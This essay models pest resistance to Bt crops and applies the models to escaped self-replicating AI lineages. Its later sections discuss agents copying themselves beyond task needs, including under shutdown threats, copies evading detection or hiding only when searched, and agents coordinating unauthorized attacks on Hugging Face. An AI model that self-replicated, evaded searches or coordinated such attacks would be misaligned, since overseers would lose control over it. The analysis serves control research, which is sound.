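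Field biologists would probably miss such a step. Campagne and colleagues report that many genetic studies of moths could detect only values of F above 0.1. One genetic survey of European corn borers found no significant departure from random mating, but later work found that they mate within about 50 metres, which may amount to 5% like-with-like mating. RS survival is no easier to measure. The usual definition of a high dose allows 5% of RS insects to survive. At that survival rate, even with a fitness cost of 25%, Campagne and colleagues found that a refuge must typically exceed 25% to last about 40 generations. A 5% refuge would last that long only if ε stayed below 0.007.

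Their result seems to contradict the claim that non-random mating matters least, but the models produce non-random mating in different ways. Campagne and colleagues fix F and hold everything else constant. In Ives and Andow's model, insects mate with their neighbours because they stay near home, which also weakens selection and leaves R-carrying males with fewer mates. So whether an F of 0.025 in the field would be as damaging as the table suggests depends on its cause. The effect would be closest to the table's if siblings mated with each other and then spread their eggs widely.

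Resistance can spread quickly despite a large refuge if it is dominant, as it was in an African stem borer in South Africa. From 1998 to 2004, the refuge covered more than 70% of the maize in the affected area, and resistance did not detectably reduce the insects' fitness. Campagne and colleagues calculated that the frequency of the R allele would pass 10% within 11 to 16 generations, and it took fewer than 16. The insects mated, but mating could not help because the toxin did not kill their RS offspring.

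### The global record

In global counts of practical resistance, each combination of pest species, country and Bt toxin is a separate case. Tabashnik and Carrière's *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* also requires that more than half the insects in a population be resistant. Their 2019 paper, *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, counted 19 cases. The 2026 paper *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* gives at least 35, in 11 species and eight countries.

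Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023), in *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops*, analysed 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country from the first 25 years of Bt crops. According to Vietnam Agriculture, they found 26 cases of practical resistance and 17 early warnings, in which fewer than half the insects were resistant and the crop still worked. The other 30 showed no measurable decline in susceptibility. Practical resistance took 6.6 years to appear on average, and half the cases were in the United States, partly because it grows a lot of Bt crops and monitors pests closely.

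The field evidence that a high dose matters is clearer than the evidence that mating does. Campagne and colleagues cite an earlier review that found ten cases in which resistance had spread to more than 1% of insects, none of them involving a high dose. The species with practical resistance are all moths or beetles that reproduce by mating, so these cases cannot show what a refuge achieves without mating.

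### Pink bollworm in Arizona, India and China

Tabashnik (2025) reported in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* that the pink bollworm, which eats cotton seeds, did not become resistant to Bt cotton in US fields in more than 28 years. But growers relied on refuges for only the first ten of those years. In 2006 Arizona began to replace refuges with mass releases of sterile moths as part of an eradication programme, and in 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton.

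A wild moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no young, whichever alleles it carries. The releases were especially useful once Bt cotton had made wild moths scarce, because the few survivors were then surrounded by sterile partners. Ives and colleagues warn that resistance evolves fastest when a pest is close to disappearing, since the refuge then produces few susceptible insects. The sterile moths made up for that shortage. The method requires mating, so it would do nothing against an aphid clone. The years after 2006 provide little evidence about refuges.

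The first ten years are more informative. Campagne and colleagues report that pink bollworms complete three to six generations a year in China and India. A similar rate in Arizona would give 30 to 60 generations over those ten years. Without mating or fitness costs, resistance would have taken over in about 6 generations with a 10% refuge and 20 with a 50% refuge. If resistant insects were present at the usual frequency from the start, something besides relaxed selection must have helped delay resistance. Dilution may have helped. Fitness costs may have too, because the average costs that Carrière and Tabashnik found in pests without practical resistance would delay takeover by a resistant clone for 114 generations with a 50% refuge.

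In India, farmers planted few refuges, and resistance to cotton containing two Bt toxins became widespread, according to *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*. Campagne and colleagues list R as passing 10% there in fewer than 30 generations. The contrast with Arizona fits the standard theory, but refuges provide both susceptible mates and relaxed selection, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

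India and Arizona differed in other ways too. The 2019 review recommends that Indian growers shorten the cotton season and destroy crop residues, which suggests that the pest had more time and shelter there. Gryspeirt and Grégoire note that India has grown one-toxin and two-toxin cotton side by side since 2006. Insects can adapt to the shared toxin on one-toxin cotton and then face only one effective toxin on two-toxin cotton. American growers also planted both types between 2003 and 2010, but Arizona was releasing sterile moths in the later part of that period.

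Tabashnik reports that resistance in China's pink bollworms rose and then fell as refuges increased. Pest control also failed less there than elsewhere, and *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* describes limited documented practical failure. Dilution alone can only slow the rise of R, so the fall suggests that fitness costs or susceptible insects arriving from elsewhere were involved. Pink bollworm resistance does carry fitness costs, so larger refuges probably let those costs select against R in more of the population.

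### Western corn rootworm and the missing high dose

Western corn rootworm larvae eat maize roots. With the h of 0.36 mentioned earlier, many RS larvae survive on the Bt crop, so dilution fails even if every resistant beetle finds a susceptible mate. With a 20% refuge, an R allele starting at 0.1% would more than double each generation and become the majority in about eight generations. Rootworms have one generation a year, so this matches field resistance, which appeared within eight years. The agreement is partly luck, because nobody knows the true starting frequency and the calculation assumes that the toxin kills every SS larva.

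Seed companies responded by combining several toxins, and later by adding RNA interference, which silences a gene the insect needs. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* found more damage to these multi-toxin crops where rootworms already resisted the Bt toxins. According to Inf'OGM's *25 years later, insecticidal GMOs face insect resistance*, the 2023 global review concluded that western corn rootworms in the United States resist every Bt toxin that crops now use against them.

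The low dose may not be the only reason refuges failed against the rootworm, however. Planting the same Bt maize in a field year after year exposes every generation that lives there, and mating near where the beetles emerge would also raise F. Farmers who skip the refuge make both problems worse. Any of these could have sped up resistance even if the dose had been high.

### A large refuge against dominant resistance

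The cotton bollworm in northern China is the closest field case to a refuge that works without dilution. RS insects get about 80% of the survival advantage of resistance (h = 0.79), so the crop does not remove them. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* tracked the mutation responsible by screening the DNA of nearly 11,000 moths. Its frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016, and was still 10% in 2020.

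Meanwhile, farmers cut their cotton planting by 78% between 2010 and 2019 and planted more maize, apparently because cotton had become less profitable. Bollworms also eat maize, and maize in China was not a Bt crop, so it served as a refuge. The effective refuge, which weights each crop by how many bollworms it produces, averaged 66% from 2007 to 2015 and 85% from 2016 to 2019. In simulations without any refuge, the mutation's frequency exceeded 75% by 2007. In simulations that included all non-Bt host plants, it was 13% in 2020, close to the observed 10%.

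The researchers checked whether insecticides could explain the change. Sprays against bollworms had become less frequent on cotton and more frequent on other crops, which would shrink the effective refuge rather than enlarge it. The comparison was not an experiment, though, and immigration or other resistance mutations might also have affected the trend.

The related corn earworm offers a rough contrast in the United States, where Bt varieties covered on average more than 75% of maize and cotton land from 2009 to 2020 and many earworm populations evolved practical resistance. Cotton bollworm resistance was not recessive in Australia either (h = 0.3), but it stayed rare while growers planted single-toxin cotton under rules that required at least 70% of the cotton to be non-Bt. These comparisons favour relaxed selection as the explanation, but only for refuges several times larger than the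 5–20% that most Bt growers plant.

Mating may still have helped to stop the mutation's spread in China. The study measured a 0.36 reduction in fitness in RR insects and none in RS insects. With an 85% refuge, RS insects do better than either homozygote, because they survive on Bt cotton and lose no fitness elsewhere. When they mate with one another, a quarter of their young are RR and have the lower fitness. Using the study's figures, and assuming that the toxin kills every SS insect, R's frequency would stop rising at roughly 11–17%, depending on how one interprets the study's measure of incomplete resistance.

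In a clonal pest with the same traits, RS mothers would have only RS daughters, so resistance would never reduce the daughters' fitness and the RS clone would keep spreading. A haploid pest or a copied program has no RS form, so the outcome would depend on whether resistance slowed its carriers down. These are inferences from the measured fitness values, since nobody has observed such a clone.

### How to separate dilution from relaxed selection

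Researchers could use monitoring data to tell whether dilution is working before resistance becomes common. If resistance is recessive and insects mate at random, the growth rate of R is proportional to its frequency, q. With a 20% refuge and no crowding, R grows by 0.4% per generation at q = 0.001 and by 4% at q = 0.01. If resistance is dominant or the pest is clonal, R grows at a constant rate while it is rare. Crowding in the refuge would make R grow faster, but its growth rate would still rise with its frequency in the first case and stay constant in the second.

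In northern China, the share of resistant bollworm larvae grew by about 45% a year from 2010 to 2016. A constant growth rate fitted the data well, as expected if resistance is dominant, although seven annual measurements are too few to rule out some acceleration. To detect the acceleration expected of a recessive allele, researchers would need to track it over at least a tenfold rise in frequency, which they can do with DNA screening while RR insects are still too rare to find in feeding tests.

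A cage experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would keep moths on a mixture of 80% Bt plants and 20% ordinary plants. In half of the cages, all adults would mate together. In the other half, adults would mate only with those from the same type of plant. The mated females would then lay eggs across all the plants in their cage. The toxin would reach the same share of eggs in both groups, so any difference in how fast resistance evolved would come from mating alone.

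The table gives the expected number of generations until more than half of the eggs are RR, assuming recessive resistance, no fitness cost, no crowding, and a toxin that kills all SS and RS larvae.

| Starting frequency of R | All adults mate together | Bt survivors mate only with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 7 |
| 0.001 | about 260 | 10 |

Whether the experiment can detect a difference between the two groups depends on the starting frequency of the R allele. Laboratories usually start with a high frequency so that resistance evolves quickly, but at 0.1 the groups would differ by only one generation. At 0.05 they would differ by four generations, and a cage would need about 4,000 eggs to contain ten RR insects. At 0.01 they would differ by 24 generations, but the cage would need 100,000 eggs to contain the same ten.

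Adding a third group of aphids, with RR and SS clones on treated and untreated plants, would also test the clone formula. If refuges delay resistance in mating pests mainly by relaxing selection, separating the Bt survivors should make little difference, even at low starting frequencies. If the arithmetic above is right, the separated insects should become resistant almost as fast as the aphids.

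## Whether escaped AI lineages fit the models and could be left running

The calculations for AI copies have all assumed a population that already multiplies outside anyone's control and in which copies able to evade detection are rare. Researchers have only partly tested these assumptions. Even if they hold, defenders using a refuge would have to let susceptible copies run on other people's machines, and the number they could safely accept might be very small.

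### Can AI systems found lasting lineages?

A copied AI starts a lineage only if it and its copies make further copies faster than defenders shut them down. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, therefore count a system as a new member of a population only if it is running and can help to add others, so moving a file to another computer does not count.

Success rates on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute used simplified tasks in controlled settings and found no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously. It judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get into new computing resources and keep their access, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible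 to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A lineage needs continued access to survive. But the newest models the institute covered date from October 2025, and later ones may do better.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents make more copies of themselves than they need. They put 21 models in charge of services on a managed cluster of computers, with tasks such as keeping responses fast as traffic rose. Starting extra copies was a sensible way to do this, so they counted how often an agent started more than the task required. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to do so. In the traffic task, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen started 6.6 copies per trial on average and exceeded the requirement every time, while Claude started 2 on average and never exceeded it.

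How often the models copied themselves also depended on the instructions. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials, down from nine, while Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in all ten. Selection could presumably act on such differences if copies inherited them. But the agents had been given tools to manage the cluster they were working on, so the study does not show whether copies could survive elsewhere.

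In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite two studies to show that AI systems can already copy themselves. By their account, the systems in one study, by Pan and co-authors, did so without explicit prompting, and those in the other made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. Zhang and colleagues instead group the study by Pan and co-authors with work that measured ability through direct instructions or artificial benchmarks. Müller and colleagues also say that the copying they cite does not yet result from evolution.

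These tests show that several of the necessary abilities exist, but the clone formula applies only to a lineage that persists. None of the tests, as described, followed copies over many generations while someone tried to remove them. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, adds that evidence of natural selection among deployed AI systems would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

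### Shared machines and the cost of hiding

Susceptible copies could hold back resistant ones by crowding, as susceptible bacteria did in the vials, only if both kinds needed the same machines. Cadotte expects lineages to compete for computing capacity, login credentials and places to run, but Crawley and Tanaka assume that none of these runs short at the population sizes they model. Neither the two papers nor the replication studies measure competition between copies.

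In the crowding formula, resistant copies' growth falls in proportion to the share of machines already occupied. Suppose a million machines could each host one copy. To cut the growth of resistant copies by 80%, defenders would have to let other copies fill about 800,000 machines. If the escaped population occupied only 1% of the machines, crowding would slow resistant copies by about 1%. These figures are an inference from the biology, but they imply that containment by crowding would do little until an outbreak was already enormous.

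Long containment could also change the tolerated population. Hansen and colleagues suggest that it could favour cells that compete well in a controlled population, which might then hold back resistant cells more effectively and so help the patient. But in software, by inference, it would favour copies that are better at taking and keeping machines.

The other effect that could restrain resistant clones is a fitness cost, c, but a refuge can reverse resistance only if cP > w(1 − P). No study discussed here has measured c for an AI lineage that evades shutdown. It could be large if a copy had to run slowly or stay inactive much of the time to avoid notice, or close to zero if evasion required only a small change to the code.

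Software may also be able to avoid a fitness cost that an insect cannot. A moth with a damaged gut receptor has the same receptor on Bt plants and ordinary ones, but a program could run normally and hide only when it detected a search. If it did this reliably, c would be close to zero on unsearched machines, and no refuge could reverse the trait's spread. This too is an inference, and it depends on whether a copy can tell when someone is looking for it.

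### Resistance by design

Mutations arise regardless of what an insect needs, so an R allele usually starts out rare. Useful traits in AI systems may not depend on chance in this way. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors expect evolving AI to pass on traits it acquires while running and to improve by design.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines self-evolving agents by three conditions. An agent's changes to itself must respond to some signal of success, they must last beyond the current session, and the agent must decide on its own when and what to change. An agent that stores every conversation does not meet the first condition, and a model that people retrain does not meet the last. Several research systems meet all three, including agents that write their own tools and agents that redesign their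 own code.

It matters to defenders whether an agent changes its stored text or its model's weights. Lin and colleagues describe changes to stored text, such as instructions and memories, as reversible, whereas nobody can precisely undo changes to weights. They also expect a useful tool to stay in the agent's library through later generations, which suggests that a tool that helped a copy evade detection would stay too.

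Suppose no copy can evade detection at first, but 1% of the susceptible copies that survive each search then work out how. Resistant copies become the majority after three rounds with a 10% refuge and after seven with a 50% refuge. If only one survivor in a thousand succeeds in each round, they become the majority after four rounds with the 10% refuge. The delay now depends on how quickly copies find a solution and hardly on whether resistance existed beforehand.

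In this example the resistance comes from the refuge. If defenders searched every machine and caught every copy, none would be left to work on the problem. Hansen and colleagues calculated a similar risk for tumours, in which surviving susceptible cells mutate to resistance, but deliberate redesign could produce resistance far more often than mutation does.

Lineages might still be slow to design resistance, or unable to. A copy on an unsearched machine never encounters the search, so it may learn nothing about what gave the others away. A copy that the search finds could learn something, but defenders shut it down. Resistance would then arise mainly from changes that copies made for other reasons, and the assumption that it starts rare might hold. But if copies reported to one another before defenders shut them down, the survivors could use that information. How quickly lineages could design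 resistance therefore depends partly on how well they communicate, and none of these works measures it.

### A refuge could push copies past a critical number

Communication also affects growth. Crawley and Tanaka compare agents that work alone with agents that cooperate to obtain computing resources. Suppose each agent working alone makes one attempt per time interval, which succeeds with probability q and, if successful, adds κ new agents on average. Defenders and expired accounts remove a share μ of all agents in each interval. A population of N agents then gains κqN agents on average and loses μN, so it grows if κq is larger than μ, whatever its size.

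Cooperating agents make one joint attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with their number, N. If it succeeds, each member can add κ new agents. The population now grows when κp(N) exceeds μ and shrinks when there are too few agents to reach that level. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

To describe how the chance of success rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps. More agents can explore more sequences, but each extra step multiplies the number to check, so the benefit of adding agents diminishes. Their equation is

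p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the chance of success measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β describes how much cooperation helps. Setting κp(N) equal to μ gives the critical number:

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% chance of success, but growth requires 20%. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, the critical number, above which the population grows, is only about 463. The laboratory might be reassured that a population of 16 would shrink, but 500 agents of the same kind would grow.

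A refuge lowers this number because it reduces losses. Suppose κ is 1, searches cause all the losses, and defenders leave a share P of the machines unsearched. Losses then fall from 20% of the agents to 20% × (1 − P). The critical numbers below follow from Crawley and Tanaka's equation, but applying it to refuges is an inference.

| Machines left unsearched | Agents lost per interval | Critical number |
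|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 463 |
| 10% | 18% | 229 |
| 30% | 14% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 16 |

If defenders leave a tenth of the machines unsearched, the number of agents needed for growth halves. If they leave half unsearched, even a population of 16 agents, as in the laboratory's test, would no longer shrink. Removing 30% of the agents per interval instead of 20% would raise the number needed for growth to about 21,000. A strong early response could therefore push a population of cooperating agents below the number it needs to grow, and it would then shrink.

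The extra susceptible copies in a refuge could help the resistant ones if the two kinds worked together, since each copy would make a joint attempt more likely to succeed. Competition for machines would hold the resistant copies back, but only when machines were scarce. Containment by crowding therefore requires a population close to the most the machines can support. If cooperation also has a critical number, a population that large would usually be above it, and would grow again whenever defenders relaxed.

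Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not claim that any existing population is near its critical number. The supporting evidence comes from other kinds of task. In experiments they cite, success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. OpenAI has published results for groups of up to 16 agents on security tasks, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. The model also assumes that each agent's risk of removal stays the same as the population grows. If larger populations were easier to notice, that risk would rise, and growth might stop or never begin.

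### An authorized population can keep producing escapes

Some AI systems have permission to copy themselves, for example to divide up a large programming job. Cadotte's model follows such an authorized population, H, and the unauthorized copies that come from it, U. In each generation the authorized population grows by a factor a. Each unauthorized copy leaves b successors on average, and each authorized copy produces a small number of unauthorized ones. Cadotte writes that last number as c, but it appears here as e, for escape rate, because c already stands for fitness cost. The equations are

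H′ = aH and U′ = bU + eH.

If b is below 1, every unauthorized line eventually dies out. New escapes can nevertheless keep the unauthorized population growing. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the authorized population, so U′ = aU. Substituting this into the second equation gives aU = bU + eH, and therefore

U/H = e/(a − b).

With a = 1.1, b = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the ratio is 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7 unauthorized copies for every 100 authorized ones. If we start with 1,000 authorized copies and no escapes, the equations give the following numbers.

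| Generation | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized per 100 authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1,611 | 26 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 43 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 117,391 | 1,957 | 1.7 |

Improving the search for escaped copies has a limited effect. Even if defenders shut down every unauthorized copy before it left a successor (b = 0), there would still be 0.9 new escapes per 100 authorized copies in each generation. Preventing escapes has no such limit. Halving e halves the ratio of unauthorized to authorized copies, and reducing e to zero removes the problem once the existing lines die out. If the authorized population stopped growing (a = 1), the unauthorized one would persist at 20 copies for every 1,000 authorized ones.

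A refuge would raise b, since copies on unsearched machines survive longer and leave more successors. At b = 0.9 the ratio would be 5 per 100 instead of 1.7. Each escape would lead to an average of ten unauthorized copies in total, counting the first, instead of two. With more copies, a way of evading detection would have more chances to arise. Cadotte compares this with animal diseases that spread poorly among people but keep crossing over to them, and so get repeated chances to adapt.

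Suppose one escape in a thousand can evade detection from the start. With the figures in the table, total escapes reach 1,000 after about 25 generations, when the authorized population has grown only elevenfold. On average, one of those escapes will be resistant. If its line averages more than one successor per copy, it can keep growing without further escapes.

An authorized population is a little like the refuge next to a Bt field, because the individuals that leave it are mostly susceptible. But escaped copies do not mate with resistant survivors as moths do, so they only add to the number of unauthorized copies. They could make resistant lines a smaller share of that number, as the newcomers did in the models of Helps and colleagues, but the resistant lines could still grow. For example, if a resistant line grew by 5% per generation while the other unauthorized copies grew by 10%, its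 share would fall even as its size doubled about every 14 generations.

Defenders also need a living reserve less than farmers do. Farmers can preserve susceptible moths in the field only by letting them breed there, whereas a developer can store a susceptible model as a file and restart it at any time.

The escape rate may not stay constant either. Cadotte shows that selection can raise a population's average rate of unauthorized copying even if no agent's own rate changes. Suppose that half of the authorized copies have an escape rate of 1% and half have a rate of 3%, and that the second group leaves twice as many successors. The average rate rises from 2% to about 2.3% after one generation and 2.6% after two, and approaches 3%. A developer who tested each type separately would miss this rise, because neither type's rate changes.

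His results on changing rules bear on pausing searches, as doctors pause treatment in adaptive therapy. He finds that alternating two sets of rules can make a population grow when it would die out under either set alone. For example, one rule might let each copy on rented servers start two copies on office computers, but stop copies on office computers from starting any. The other rule does the reverse. Under either rule alone, the population is gone after two generations. If defenders alternate them, a population that starts on the rented servers doubles every generation. A refuge that moved from place to place could fail in the same way.

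### Complete control or domestication

Müller and his co-authors distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which reproduction depends on what survives in an open environment. They want to prevent the ecosystem scenario. According to the HUN-REN Centre, they say that AI reproduction must stay under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", because anything less would select for escape. They say this danger does not depend on AI being very intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals, and an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need.

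Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that AI is still domesticated, because people choose which models to develop further, and companies, regulators and customers all prefer obedient ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones become parents of the next generation. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people supply the programming tests that decide which agents become parents, and that none of the agents reproduce on their own.

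Müller and colleagues had objected that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public, so no central breeder controls them. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes produced the breeds of dogs, and that this was still domestication. He accepts that bad actors can breed harmful AI, but says the harm then comes from human intentions. He also denies that greater intelligence brings a wish to escape, since chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a version of his essay from May 2026, cites a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, in which they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents.

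Boudry agrees with the other side that AI systems reproducing without supervision would probably be very hard to eradicate, because every attempt would select for evasion. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe, and he wants well-behaved AI systems to hunt the others. The comparison is weaker if a lineage can design its own evasion, because computer viruses have depended on human programmers for new ideas.

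Müller and colleagues answer that even human-controlled breeding could go wrong. Evaluators of a complex system can observe only how it behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, for example, 10,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. They argue that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the worst outcomes include the collapse of society. They also cite the studies of self-copying as evidence that AI could already move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

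In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that opaque systems carry risks but notes that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. He objects that a blanket precautionary principle ignores the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, as with opposition to genetically modified crops, though he allows that irreversible catastrophes may justify an exception. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

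An incident in July 2026 complicates Boudry's claim that current systems do nothing until someone asks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a security test. Crawley and Tanaka describe how the agents used a message board to share weaknesses they had found and to coordinate unauthorized attacks. Crawley and Tanaka also count recruiting agents that are already running as one way for a population to grow. The incident is evidence that agents can pursue unauthorized goals together, but OpenAI had started those agents. It does not show natural selection among escaped copies.

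Müller and colleagues are right that imperfect control selects for evasion in any population that lasts. Cadotte's equations suggest that control need not be perfect at every step, since a lineage dies out if its members average fewer than one successor each. But imperfect control works only if escapes also stop and no variant averages more than one successor. A refuge would make both conditions harder to meet and would conflict with the ban that both sides support.

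### What researchers would need to measure

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether each AI deployment could become a lineage, based on whether it can start new instances, pass on changes, produce variation, face selection and reach outside resources. They also want developers to keep records of descent for instructions, memories, tools, adapters and merged models. These records would let researchers estimate several of the missing quantities during authorized use. Other quantities would require experiments in sealed networks, where copies cannot reach outside machines.

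| Open question | Measurement | How the result would bear on a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Do lineages last? | Successors per copy over many generations, with searches under way | Below 1 for every variant, lines die out and nobody needs a refuge |
| Do copies compete? | Growth of evading copies alone and mixed with detectable ones, on a fixed number of machines | Equal growth would rule out containment by crowding |
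| What does evasion cost? | Change in the ratio of evading to detectable copies, with no searches | The cost c gives the smallest refuge that could reverse resistance |
| Can lineages design resistance? | Share of detectable lines that become undetectable per round, with and without reports from copies already caught | A high share would make a refuge a source of resistance |
| Does cooperation create a critical number? | Chance of success at several population sizes, and the rate of removal | A tolerated population would have to stay well below that number |
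| How often do authorized systems escape? | Unauthorized copies per authorized copy, for each variant | The rate e sets the number that escapes would sustain |

To settle Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues, researchers would need to know who or what decides which systems leave successors. If records showed that people approved nearly every copy, Boudry's description would fit. If inherited differences predicted how many successors a system left, and no one was choosing among the systems, AI systems would have entered the ecosystem scenario.

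The critical number is hard to measure with small tests. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the chance of success is 10% with 16 agents, about 12% with 32 and about 22% with 1,024. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise between 16 and 32 agents, at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would need roughly 3,300 attempts at each size. Detecting the rise between 16 and 1,024 would take about 140 at each size. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and repeating the estimate for each new generation of models.
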